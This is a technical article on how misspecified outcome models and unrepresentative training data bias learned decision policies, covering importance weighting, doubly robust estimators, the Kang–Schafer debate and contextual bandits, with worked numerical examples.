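# Bias in Learned Decision Policies from Misspecified Models and Unrepresentative Training Contexts

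## How a learned policy comes to err in the contexts it rarely saw

A learned decision policy is a rule, fitted to past data, that picks an action for each case, such as a drug for a patient, an exercise for a student, or a reply to a chatbot user. The policy can be systematically wrong about some kinds of case when its underlying model cannot represent the true relationship between cases and outcomes and the data contain few cases of those kinds. The fit then follows the common cases and tends to leave its largest errors on the rare ones. More data from the same source do not correct these errors, because the rare cases remain the same small share of the data.

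Statisticians worked out the basic theory of these errors between the 1960s and the 1980s, but researchers still disagree about the remedy. Some weight the data to resemble the population the policy will serve. Others fit a richer model to unweighted data. A third group prefers to use fitting methods that guard against the worst cases and to deliberately collect more data in contexts with few records.

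### Contexts, actions and rewards

Suppose the staff of an online course must decide whether to send each new student a weekly reminder. The context is what they know about the student beforehand (age, schooling, entry quiz score). The actions, called "arms" in the bandit literature, are to remind or not to remind. The reward is a number the staff want to be high, such as how many units the student finishes. They observe the reward only for the action they took.

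A policy, usually written $\pi$, assigns an action, or probabilities of actions, to each context. Kallus (2019), in *More Efficient Policy Learning via Optimal Retargeting*, defines its value as the average reward it earns:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid X)\,\mu(a\mid X)\Big]$$

Here $\mu(a\mid X)$ is the expected reward of action $a$ in context $X$, and the outer average is over contexts only. A policy's value therefore depends on the population of contexts, and can be high in one population and low in another. The best policy takes the action with the highest $\mu$ in every context. Regret is the reward lost by following another policy instead.

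Because $\mu$ is unknown, the usual approach is to fit an outcome model, which predicts the reward of an action in a context, and then to choose the action with the highest predicted reward. The data may come from a finished trial or old records, or the learner may gather them as it goes. A contextual bandit, for example, repeatedly receives a context, picks an action and observes only that action's reward, so its early choices affect its later data.

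The people in the data may differ from the people the policy will serve. Dimakopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Linear Contextual Bandits*, give the example of an online course whose early adopters differ from later students. Suppose the first intake is mostly working graduates and later intakes include many school-leavers. The later mix is the target population, the distribution of contexts in which the policy will operate. If a school-leaver with a given quiz score gains as much from a reminder in the first year as in the third, and only the number of school-leavers changes, this is covariate shift. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, formally define it as a change in the distribution of the covariates (here, the contexts) between source and target while the distribution of the response given the covariates stays the same.

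The way cases are selected for training can change the relationship between inputs and outcomes without anyone noticing. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, imagine a study that predicts tumour volume from a CT scan. If the researchers discard noisy images, selection depends only on the image, so the relationship between image and tumour volume stays the same. But if patients who received a low dose of contrast agent are less likely to enter the study, that relationship changes, because the dose affects how a tumour of a given size looks.

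Early adopters can differ from later ones in both measured and unmeasured ways. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied the energy company Opower, which sent American households reports comparing their electricity use with their neighbours'. The programme ran as 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. Allcott used data from the first ten sites, some 508,000 households, to predict the average effect at the next 101, adjusting for measured household characteristics. The predictions overshot the actual saving by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, a large error given that press reports credited the programme with savings of about 2%. Utilities in environmentally minded areas had adopted the programme first, and utilities had often started with their heaviest users, who respond most. But some of the gap came from unmeasured differences between sites.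 That part went beyond covariate shift, and reweighting the measured characteristics could not have corrected it.

### Two places where the truth can be missing

A model is misspecified when it cannot represent the true function, and well-specified (or realizable) when it can. In policy learning, the term applies to both the outcome model and the policy class, which is the set of rules the designer allows. The outcome model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces $\mu$, and the policy class is misspecified if it leaves out the best rule.

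Outcome models are often wrong. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, give several reasons: the process that generates rewards is rarely known, relevant features go unrecorded or are measured with error, and practitioners often deliberately choose a simple working model because it is more stable on small samples. Restrictions on the policy class also tend to be deliberate. Kallus mentions designers who want to keep ethnic or racial features out of the decision, although the analysis may need them to correct for confounding, and others who want a rule simple enough to read.

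A misspecified outcome model can produce a poor policy even when the policy class contains the best one. Qian and Murphy (2011), in *Performance guarantees for individualized treatment rules*, construct a small example. A patient's context is a number $X$, spread evenly between −1 and 1. A fair coin picks action +1 or −1, and the expected reward is $(X-\tfrac13)^2$ times the action. Action +1 is never worse, so the best rule gives it to everyone, for an expected reward of 4/9, or about 0.44. The analyst fits a model in which the action's effect is linear in $X$. This model can produce any rule with a single cut-off, including "+1 for everyone". But the line closest to the curve in squared error is $\tfrac49-\tfrac23X$, which turns negative above $X=\tfrac23$. The sixth of patients above that point get the wrong action, and the expected reward falls to 29/81, about 0.36. This happens because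 least squares minimizes the distance to the curve, while the policy depends only on the sign of the fitted effect. More data would not help, because the calculation already uses the whole population.

Kallus proves that if a policy class contains a policy that is best in every context, reweighting the contexts by any positive weights leaves the set of best policies in the class unchanged. If the class contains no such policy, the search has to accept worse decisions in some contexts to get better ones in others, and its answer is best only for the population that the weights describe. In Qian and Murphy's example, a search for the cut-off with the highest true value would therefore find "+1 for everyone" under any positive weighting. The loss in that example comes entirely from using the outcome model to choose the policy.

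### What a wrong model converges to

Analysts often fit models by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. The classical theory assumes that some parameter value is true. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) builds on conditions Peter Huber gave in 1967 to show that, even when no parameter value is true, the estimate converges to a well-defined limit as data accumulate. That limit may not be the quantity the analyst wanted to estimate.

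Geyer (2003) sets out the reasoning in the lecture notes *5601 Notes*. For a fixed parameter value $\theta$, the law of large numbers implies that the average log likelihood of the sample tends to its expectation under the true distribution. The maximum likelihood estimate maximises the sample average, so under suitable conditions it tends to the value $\theta^*$ that maximises the expectation. Maximising that expectation is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The limit is therefore the member of the model closest to the true distribution by this measure. The textbook *The Statistical Compass* (2026) calls it "the actual target of the fitting procedure" when the model is wrong.

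With squared error the limit has an explicit formula. Let $P$ be the distribution of the training data and let the model be linear, predicting $\beta^\top X$ for a vector of features $X$ that includes a constant. (With several actions, one can fit such a model for each.) Then, as Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, write it,

$$\beta(P)=\arg\min_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_P\big[(\mu(X)-\beta^\top X)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_P[XX^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_P[X\,\mu(X)].$$

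This is a projection, the member of the model class closest to the truth on average over the training data. The subscript $P$ matters because the average weights each region by its share of the data. A region that holds 90% of the data supplies 90% of the terms, so a small improvement there can outweigh a large error in a region that holds 1%. Buja and colleagues prove that the fitted coefficients depend on where the contexts lie if and only if the true function is nonlinear. A line fitted to data from the left end of a curve therefore differs from one fitted to data from the right end, even though both are computed correctly.

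With Qian and Murphy's curve, suppose the trial draws 90% of its patients from the half with $X$ below zero and 10% from the half above, evenly within each half, while the target population remains evenly spread over the whole range. The least-squares line then crosses zero at about 0.28 instead of 0.67. Every patient with $X$ below zero still gets the right action, but among those with $X$ above zero, the share who get the wrong one rises from a third to 72%. Despite these added errors, the average value drops only slightly, from 0.358 to 0.346, because the choice between the actions barely matters for patients with $X$ near a third.

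The dependence also arises outside linear models and squared error. *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect* (2026) considers yes-or-no outcomes and defines a "least false" parameter, which minimises the average distance to the truth over the distribution of contexts. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) calls a fitted quantity well-specified if it stays the same for every acceptable distribution of the inputs. By that standard, the paper says, real applications have only degrees of misspecification.

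How large a model's error appears also depends on where the data lie. Buja and colleagues point out that nearly any smooth curve looks straight over a narrow range. If the curve is quadratic and the data are evenly spread, halving the range divides the mean squared gap between the curve and its best-fitting line by sixteen. A model trained on a course's homogeneous first intake can therefore fit its data almost perfectly and still fail on the second intake. Testing it on held-out students from the first intake would not reveal the problem, since they fall in the same narrow range.

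### Lasting bias, sampling noise and unfairness

Buja and colleagues split each observed outcome into three parts:

$$Y=\beta^\top X+\eta(X)+\varepsilon.$$

The first term is the best linear prediction. The second, $\eta(X)=\mu(X)-\beta^\top X$, is the gap between the true mean outcome and that prediction in context $X$. The third is noise, the scatter of individual outcomes around their true mean. Noise makes an estimate vary from sample to sample, and so does $\eta(X)$, because each sample contains a different set of contexts. This variation shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, but $\eta(X)$ itself does not shrink. In a context where it equals −2, the predictions of a model fitted to a billion records will still be 2 too high.

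In statistics, bias means a lasting error in a particular direction. In public debate it more often means unfairness, a judgement about who bears the errors and whether they should. Dockès and colleagues describe the connection in medicine, where a system may perform worse for groups that the data under-represent and so deliver care of uneven quality. But either kind of bias can occur without the other. A small group may suffer many wrong decisions purely because its estimates are noisy, without any lasting error. And a model that overstates everyone's expected reward by the same amount under every action is statistically biased, but it changes nobody's treatment because the ranking of the actions is unaffected.

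### Model right or wrong, data representative or not

Crossing the two conditions gives four cases, which behave quite differently as the sample grows.

When the model is correct and the data are representative, the policy falls short of the optimum only because of noise. Qian and Murphy show that if the outcome model is linear, correct and of fixed size, and every action has at least some minimum probability in every context, the fitted policy's value approaches the best value at a rate of at least $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of records.

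Unrepresentative training data do little harm when the model is correctly specified. Zhang and colleagues consider a family of weighted fits that ranges from no correction for covariate shift to full correction, and all of them converge to the same coefficients when the model is correct. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) conclude more generally, in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, that covariate shift matters for learning parameters only when the model is misspecified. This result holds as the sample grows without bound. In a finite sample, the coefficients on features that matter mainly in rare contexts are estimated from few records, so predictions there are noisy and a policy may choose badly until enough data come in. If the training data contain no rare contexts, the result applies there only if we assume the model is correct in a region where nobody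 can check it.

A misspecified model fitted to representative data keeps a lasting error, but the fit weights each group by its share of the target population. This gives the closest fit on average for the people the policy will serve, but the fit can still be bad for a minority of them, because a group that makes up 5% of the population gets only 5% of the weight. In Qian and Murphy's original example, the trial matched the target population exactly, and a sixth of the patients still got the wrong action.

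When the model is misspecified and the training data are skewed, the fit converges to the projection for the training population instead of the target population. Zhang and colleagues show that a partial correction may still leave the limit away from the best coefficients for the target. Contexts that are common in deployment but rare in training are the most exposed to this error. Theory for the combination is less complete than for either problem alone, and *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the understanding of how the two interact as "fairly immature".

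Dockès and colleagues observed the difference between rigid and flexible models on health records from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained models on 90,000 participants to predict who smoked, and tested them on 9,000 whose ages were sometimes distributed differently. A linear model trained on a younger sample did poorly on an older one, but improved when training examples that resembled the test population were given more weight. The same weights worsened the predictions of gradient boosting, a flexible method that combines many small decision trees. The researchers' explanation is that the flexible model already captured the pattern at both ages, so the weights had no bias to remove and only added variance. These results mostly match the four cases, but the flexible model also predicted less well when its training sample had the wrong age mix, as one would expect of a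 nearly right model with limited data.

### Two groups and a model with one effect

A numerical example shows how a wrong model, skewed data and a choice of action combine. Group A makes up 90% of the training data and group B 10%, but each makes up half of the target population. The reward without treatment is set to zero. Treatment changes it by −1 for members of A and by +2 for members of B. In the training data, a fair coin decided who received treatment in both groups. The model fits a single treatment effect for everyone.

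Fitted to the raw data, the model returns the average effect in the training population:

$$0.9\times(-1)+0.1\times 2=-0.7.$$

The estimate is negative, so nobody gets treatment and the policy's value is 0. An analyst who knows the target population can instead give each record an importance weight, which is how common its context is in the target divided by how common it is in training. That comes to 0.5/0.9, about 0.56, for A and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for B. The estimate becomes

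$$0.5\times(-1)+0.5\times 2=+0.5.$$

The policy now treats everyone, which raises its value to 0.5 but leaves every member of A worse off by 1. A model with a separate effect for each group, fitted to the unweighted data, estimates effects of −1 for A and +2 for B. Its policy treats only B and has a value of 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, the highest any policy can achieve.

| Fit | Estimated effect | Who gets treatment | Value in the target population | Regret |
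|---|---|---|---|---|
| One effect, unweighted | −0.7 | Nobody | 0 | 1.0 |
| One effect, weighted to the target | +0.5 | Everybody | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One effect per group, unweighted | −1 for A, +2 for B | Group B | 1.0 | 0 |

Weighting halved the regret and moved the error from B to A. It could not remove the error, because a model with one effect can lead only to treating everybody or nobody, and the better of those earns 0.5. The policy class is misspecified here along with the outcome model, so the weights only determine which group gets the wrong decision. The policy switches from treating nobody to treating everybody when B's share of the weighted data passes one third, where the estimated effect is $-1+3\times\tfrac13=0$.

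The usual check on held-out data from the same source would not have exposed the unweighted policy's failure either. In that data, treating everybody earns −0.7 and treating nobody earns 0, so the policy that fails B looks like the right choice.

More data make the separate estimates more reliable, but they also make the single-effect model's wrong answer more precise. Suppose individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 5 and the training data hold 1,000 people, 100 of them in B. The separate estimate for B then has a standard error of 1.0 around its true value of 2. In about 2% of samples it is negative, and B wrongly goes untreated. With 100,000 people the standard error is 0.1 and that risk almost disappears. The unweighted single effect stays centred on −0.7 while its standard error falls from about 0.32 to 0.03. Weighting also adds noise. With 1,000 people the weighted estimate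 of +0.5 has a standard error of about 0.53, and roughly one sample in six would give it the wrong sign.

Even a representative sample can produce the same failure. *Does Regression Produce Representative Estimates of Causal Effects?* (Aronow and Samii, 2016) shows that regression weights people unequally when it estimates a causal effect, so its "effective sample" may look little like the population of interest. Suppose A and B each make up half of the data, and the propensity score, the probability that a person received the treatment, is 50% in A and 5% in B. A regression that allows each group its own baseline but only one treatment effect weights each group by its share times $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the propensity score. Group A gets 84% of the weight, the estimate is about −0.52, and again nobody gets treatment. Here the scarcity is of treated people in B, which is a weakness of overlap,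 the condition that every action was tried with non-negligible probability in every kind of context that matters. The corresponding correction is a propensity weight, one divided by the probability of the action each person actually received, which makes the mix of A and B the same among treated and untreated people. This brings the estimate back to +0.5, so everybody gets treatment and A is harmed as before.

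## The case for weighting the data toward the population served

Supporters of weighting assume that the model is wrong. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, do not assume a correct model in their theory, because they expect every model used in practice to be misspecified to some degree. A designer can still influence where such a model is most accurate. In an unweighted fit, this often depends on accidents such as who signed up first or which hospital kept good records. Weighting makes the fit as accurate as the model allows, on average, for the people the policy will serve.

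### Turning a training average into a target average

Fitting a model $f$ means minimising an average loss $\ell(f(x),y)$, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The analyst wants a small average loss in the target population but has outcomes only from the training population. Let $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{target}}(x)$ describe how common context $x$ is in each. The importance weight is their ratio, $w(x)=p_{\text{target}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, derive the central result as follows:

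$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[w(X)\,\ell(f(X),Y)\big]
&=\iint \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\;\ell(f(x),y)\;p_{\text{train}}(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,dy\,dx\\
&=\iint \ell(f(x),y)\;p_{\text{target}}(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,dy\,dx\\
&=\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the weighted training average, written as an integral over contexts and the outcomes in each context. The training density then cancels, leaving the target average, because $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in both populations under covariate shift. If students over fifty make up 2% of a course's first intake and 10% of later ones, each such student in the first intake gets a weight of 5, which raises the group's share to 0.02 × 5 = 0.10. The derivation fails if the distribution of outcomes in a given context differs between the populations, or if some target contexts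 never occur in training, because there are then no training examples of those contexts to weight.

Because the equality holds for every candidate $f$, as the sample grows the weighted fit converges to the projection for the target population instead of the training population. In the skewed version of Qian and Murphy's trial, weighting would recover the line from the representative trial. A sixth of all patients would still get the wrong treatment, because weighting changes only the population over which the squared errors are averaged.

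### When weighting helps, and what it costs

The standard reference is Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. It shows that when the model is misspecified, the weighted fit converges to the best parameters for the target population, while ordinary maximum likelihood generally does not. When the model is correct, both converge to the truth, and ordinary maximum likelihood is more precise. Both converge to the truth because the true parameter has the highest expected log likelihood in every context, so it also has the highest average over any mix of contexts (Tian, 2024, *Lecture 3* slides).

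The results above concern models with a fixed number of parameters. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and Kanagawa (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, studied kernel ridge regression, a more flexible method that predicts from a case's similarity to the training cases. They found that even this method needs weights to reach the best approximation for the target population if it is misspecified. Liu and Guo (2025), in *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression*, worked out how fast related weighted methods learn when the true function is too rough to belong to the class of functions the method uses. Their guarantees depend on the roughness of the function and the size of the largest weights. When the weights have no upper limit, Liu and Guo truncate them and still obtain close to the best possible rate if the true function does belong to the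 class.

The price of weighting is noise, because a few heavily weighted records can dominate the fit. A common measure is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is the number of equally weighted records whose average would be about as noisy. In the earlier two-group example, 900 records from group A have weights of 5/9 and 100 records from group B have weights of 5. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the effective sample is 360, or 36% of the records. This is why the standard error rose from about 0.32 to 0.53.

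Shimodaira's compromise raises each weight to a power, $w(x)^\lambda$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The fit is unweighted at 0 and fully corrected at 1. Values in between leave some bias but reduce the noise. The table compares three exponents on the two-group example with only 100 training records. The right answer for a model with a single effect is +0.5, and treating everybody is better than treating nobody.

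| Exponent $\lambda$ | Average estimate | Effective sample | Typical (root mean squared) error | Chance of treating everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.70 | 100% | 1.56 | 24% |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 80% | 1.35 | 41% |
| 1 | +0.50 | 36% | 1.67 | 62% |

The half-strength correction gives the most accurate estimate of the three, but full weighting leads to the better action more often. Below an exponent of about 0.68, the average estimate stays negative, so more data would make the wrong choice more certain. An exponent tuned for prediction can therefore lead to poor decisions. With 1,000 records, full weighting is best on both measures, with an error of about 0.53 against 0.83 for the half-strength correction.

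The best exponent depends on things the analyst does not know, including how wrong the model is. Instead of choosing one, Zhang and colleagues fit the model at several exponents and average the results, using the training outcomes and a sample of target contexts to decide how much each fit counts. In large samples, their average does as well as the best possible mixture of these fits if the model is misspecified, and a penalty in the criterion pushes it toward the unweighted fit if the model is correct. Both guarantees concern prediction error, and the analyst does not need to know in advance which case applies.

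### Where the weights come from

The analyst rarely knows the weights. A course team may know the age mix of future students from enrolment figures, but contexts usually have many features, and no one knows how common each combination is. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift* advises against estimating the two densities separately and dividing one by the other, because density estimation is hard and the resulting ratio tends to be inaccurate.

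Estimating the ratio directly is usually easier. One way is to pool equal numbers of training and target contexts and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a context an 80% probability of coming from the target sample, that context's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Other methods choose the ratio to minimize either the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target distribution and the reweighted training distribution or the squared error of the ratio itself. None of these methods requires outcomes from the target population.

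The analyst can also solve for weights that make chosen averages agree, such as the average age and quiz score in the weighted training data and in the target sample. Kimura and Hino warn that matching a finite list of averages may not recover the true density ratio, even with unlimited data. For some purposes this does not matter. Suppose the expected outcome is $\mu(x)=\beta^\top x$ and the weights $w_i$ sum to one. Then

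$$\sum_i w_i\,\mu(x_i)=\beta^\top\sum_i w_i x_i=\beta^\top\bar{x}_{\text{target}},$$

so any weights that match the averages of the features also give the right average outcome. If the outcome also depends on the square of age, the analyst has to match that too. Kernel mean matching extends the idea to a very large family of functions at once, which protects against more kinds of curve but makes the match harder to achieve with few records.

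Lang, Zhang and Liu (2026) derive closed-form weights for the training data in *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift*. The weights minimise the total penalty for moving the training contexts onto the target contexts, where the penalty grows with distance. Each target case passes its share of the total weight to the nearest training case, so a training case that is nearest to 30 out of 1,000 target cases gets 3% of the weight. The method needs a sensible measure of distance between cases, but no model of the outcomes or of the density ratio.

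All of these methods become harder to use as the number of features grows, partly because they correct for differences that are irrelevant to the outcome. Suppose that, in the two-group example, people with a certain phone brand also make up 10% of the training data and 50% of the target population, independently of group, and that phone brand is irrelevant to the outcome. Weighting on both features reduces the effective sample from 36% to 13% (0.36 × 0.36) without removing any more bias.

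*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by first training a neural network to compress each context into a few numbers that predict the outcome, and then estimating the density ratio of those numbers. The error bound then shrinks like $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ instead of $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+p)}$, where $d$ is the number of compressed features, $p$ is the number of original features, and $\beta$ measures the smoothness of the functions involved. With $\beta=2$, 20 original features and 3 compressed ones, halving the bound takes about 11 times as much data instead of about 4,000 times. In tests on six synthetic and real datasets, the full method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants compared.

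These rates assume that the compressed features keep everything in the context that predicts the outcome. The network learns these features from training outcomes, so it may drop one that matters mainly in rare contexts, and weighting in the compressed space could not restore it. Jiao and colleagues include the loss from an incomplete representation in their general bound, but an analyst cannot measure that loss directly without outcomes from the target population.

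### Testing a fit on the population it will serve

In ordinary cross-validation, the analyst repeatedly sets aside part of the data, fits the model to the rest, and measures the error on the part set aside. Under covariate shift, this estimates the error in the training population, so it can favour the wrong model or exponent. Sugiyama and colleagues multiply each held-out error by the importance weight of its context. A model fitted without a given record can be treated as fixed when it is tested on that record, so the derivation above applies. If the analyst leaves out one record at a time and knows the true weights, the average weighted error is an unbiased estimate of the target error of a model fitted to $n-1$ records. This holds for any loss, model or fitting method.

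In one simulation, Sugiyama and colleagues fitted straight lines to a curve, with 150 training points centred on 1 and test points centred on 2. They used cross-validation to choose the exponent on the weights from eleven values between 0 and 1. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average test error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with weighted cross-validation. Choosing the exponent using the test data would have given 0.069. In the two-group example, weighting the held-out data would correctly rank treating everybody above treating nobody.

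The weighted check is noisy for the same reason as the weighted fit, since a few heavily weighted records can determine its result. Kimura and Hino also cite experiments by Kouw and Loog in which importance-weighted estimates consistently understated the true error. This can happen when the records with the largest weights are so rare that most samples contain too few of them.

### Judging a new policy from old decisions

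Importance weights correct the mix of contexts, but records of past decisions can also be skewed because the old policy tried some actions mostly in certain contexts. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) compares three ways to estimate a new policy's value from such records. For simplicity, it assumes that the new policy, $\pi$, picks a single action in each context.

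The direct method averages the outcome model's predictions $\hat\mu$ for the actions that the new policy $\pi$ would take. Its errors come from the model, which may fit best for actions that $\pi$ seldom takes. Propensity weighting uses only the records in which the old action agrees with $\pi$, and divides each reward by the estimated propensity score $\hat e$ of the action taken, so an action taken with probability 0.1 counts ten times. The resulting estimate is accurate on average if the propensities are right, but very noisy if they are small.

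The doubly robust estimator starts with the model's prediction and uses propensity weighting to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\hat\mu(\pi(x_i)\mid x_i)+\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_i=\pi(x_i)\}}{\hat e(a_i\mid x_i)}\big(r_i-\hat\mu(a_i\mid x_i)\big)\right].$$

Here $a_i$ is the action in record $i$, $r_i$ is its reward, and the indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals one when the old and new actions agree and zero otherwise. To see why one correct component is enough, take a single context in which the model overstates the reward by $\Delta$, so that it predicts $\mu+\Delta$. The actions agree with true probability $e$, and the reward then falls short of the prediction by $\Delta$ on average. The correction therefore averages $-\Delta e/\hat e$, and the expected total is

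$$\mu+\Delta-\Delta\frac{e}{\hat e}=\mu+\Delta\left(1-\frac{e}{\hat e}\right).$$

The error is the product of the outcome model's error and the estimated propensity's relative error, so it is zero if either the outcome model ($\Delta=0$) or the propensity ($\hat e=e$) is right. If both are slightly wrong, the error can be very small. For example, if the model overstates rewards by 0.5 and the estimated propensity is 0.50 when the true value is 0.45, the remaining error is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The calculation treats the two fitted components as fixed, which analysts can ensure by fitting them to separate data.

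The doubly robust estimator is also less noisy than propensity weighting, because the large weights multiply the model's errors instead of whole rewards. Dudík and colleagues tested this by turning nine classification datasets into decision problems. For each example, they picked a label at random and revealed only whether it was correct. On the largest dataset, with 20,000 examples, the typical error in estimating a policy's error rate was 0.213 for the direct method, 0.049 for propensity weighting and 0.030 for the doubly robust estimator. The improvement was often larger when they trained policies on the estimates. With one training method on a dataset of handwritten digits, the share of wrong decisions fell from 64% with propensity weighting to 9% with the doubly robust estimator.

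The researchers chose the labels with equal probability, so they knew the propensities exactly. The experiments show how much an outcome model adds when the weights are right, but not what happens when the weights and the outcome model are both wrong. The estimator measures the policy's value in the population that supplied the records. To estimate its value in another population, the analyst also has to multiply each term in the sum by the importance weight of its context.

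### When both components are wrong

Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, tested that case by simulating a population with an average outcome of 210 and estimating that average when about half of the outcomes were missing. This has the same structure as policy evaluation, with "observed" and "missing" in place of two actions. Four hidden variables determined both the outcomes and the probability of observing them. The analyst saw only distorted versions of those variables and used them to fit a linear regression for the outcome and a logistic regression for the probability of observing it. Both models were wrong, but neither looked bad in a typical sample, where the outcome model explained 81% of the variation and each model's fitted values had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct model.

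The table gives the typical (root mean squared) error over 1,000 samples of 1,000 people each.

| Method | Both models right | Only propensity model right | Only outcome model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome regression | 1.17 | 1.72 | 1.17 | 1.72 |
| Propensity weighting | 1.81 | 1.81 | 12.10 | 12.10 |
| Doubly robust, corrected predictions | 1.17 | 1.75 | 1.49 | 157.21 |
| Doubly robust, weighted regression | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 3.33 |

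The method in the last row is the closest to the weighted fits discussed above, since it weights each record by the inverse of its propensity and then fits the outcome model. When the outcome model is wrong but the weights are right, weighting reduces the error from 1.72 to 1.35. When both are wrong, weighting nearly doubles the error.

The figure of 157 comes partly from a few samples with very large weights. In the product formula, a true propensity of 0.05 and an estimate of 0.01 give $1-e/\hat e=-4$, so the correction reverses the model's error and makes it four times as large. More data made the problem worse, since the same estimator's typical error was only 12.96 in samples of 200. Extreme samples do not explain the whole gap with plain regression, because the median error was also higher, at 5.32 against 1.15.

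The journal printed four replies. Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, attributed the failure to highly variable weights. They noted that Robins and others had published warnings about such weights years earlier, and agreed that predicting the missing outcomes from a model may be preferable when weights vary this much. They also reversed the simulation by treating the observed outcomes as missing and the missing ones as observed, and plain regression did poorly. Ridgeway and McCaffrey (2007), in *Comment*, suspected that the logistic regression used to estimate the propensities was a problem, and thought that stronger interactions between features would favour the doubly robust approach. When they added an interaction to the simulation and estimated the propensities with a more flexible method, the doubly robust estimators clearly beat plain regression.

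In their *Rejoinder* (2007), Kang and Schafer explained that regression had performed better partly by luck. Its straight-line predictions were too low for some people with missing outcomes and too high for others, and the errors nearly cancelled. But they objected that Ridgeway and McCaffrey had allowed the analyst a flexible propensity model but only a rigid outcome model. The missing interaction was easy to detect in every sample they examined, and adding it to the regression removed nearly all the bias.

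Tan (2007), in *Comment*, noted that where observations are few, a regression extrapolates with no visible sign of trouble, whereas weighting produces large weights, which show that the estimate is uncertain. In Tan's version of the simulation, a regression fitted the observed outcomes almost perfectly but was badly wrong about the missing ones. Kang and Schafer replied that plotting the regression's errors against the propensities revealed the problem. Adding terms based on the propensities made the regression as accurate as Tan's estimators.

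Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, traced the dispute to two schools of statistics, one relying on outcome models and the other on weighting. They also suggested a hybrid, which Kang and Schafer welcomed, that uses weights where propensities are moderate and regression where they are small. Both sides accepted that propensities carry useful information but disagreed about whether an analyst who finds a fault in the outcome model should correct the estimate with weights or repair the model.

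A team that randomises its own decisions and records the probabilities knows the propensities exactly, so the column with both models wrong does not apply to its propensity weights. Kang and Schafer observe that survey statisticians, who set the sampling probabilities themselves, call these estimators simply "robust". But the analyst usually has to estimate importance weights for contexts, because nobody assigns people to become early adopters with a known probability. These estimates are least reliable for the rare contexts that receive the largest weights.

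## Balancing in algorithms that learn while they decide

A contextual bandit chooses its own actions, so it can calculate the propensity scores that an analyst of old records has to estimate. This makes it well suited to weighting, which is particularly important here because the bandit's choices skew the records it learns from.

### How a bandit skews its own records

Suppose a bandit decides which students get the weekly reminder, and early results suggest that reminders help graduates but not school-leavers. The bandit then reminds mostly graduates. Bandits usually fit a separate outcome model for each action, using only the records in which they took that action. The model for reminding is therefore fitted mostly to data on graduates, and the model for not reminding mostly to data on school-leavers. If both models are straight lines and the true relationships are curved, each line is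 the best straight-line approximation for a different group of students. The gap between the lines then partly reflects the difference between the groups.

An early mistake can also last a long time. If a few unlucky records make reminders look useless for school-leavers, the bandit will rarely remind school-leavers again, so it will gather few records that could correct the mistake.

The skew can slow learning even when the model is correct. In *Estimation Considerations in Contextual Bandits*, Dimakopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2017) simulated contexts with 102 features, of which only two affected which of three arms was best. Another 51 raised or lowered the rewards of all arms equally, and the rest were noise. They compared ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients but keeps every feature, with LASSO, which sets many coefficients to zero. On 1,000 observations with randomly assigned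 arms, the two methods predicted equally well. When each method chose its own arms, LASSO had clearly lower regret. The ridge learner's early choices depended on many of the irrelevant features, so the data collected for each arm differed in those features, which distorted the comparison between arms.

### Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds

A bandit algorithm must balance exploiting the arm that looks best against exploring arms whose rewards are still uncertain. Linear Thompson sampling (LinTS) and the linear upper confidence bound algorithm (LinUCB) are two standard ways to do this. Both fit a ridge regression to each arm's records, which gives a coefficient vector $\hat\theta_a$ and a matrix $\hat V_a$ describing its uncertainty. In a new context $x$, the estimated reward of arm $a$ is $x^\top\hat\theta_a$, with variance $x^\top\hat V_a x$.

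LinTS draws a random value for each arm from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and takes the arm with the highest draw. LinUCB adds a multiple $\alpha$ of the standard deviation to each estimate and takes the arm with the highest total.

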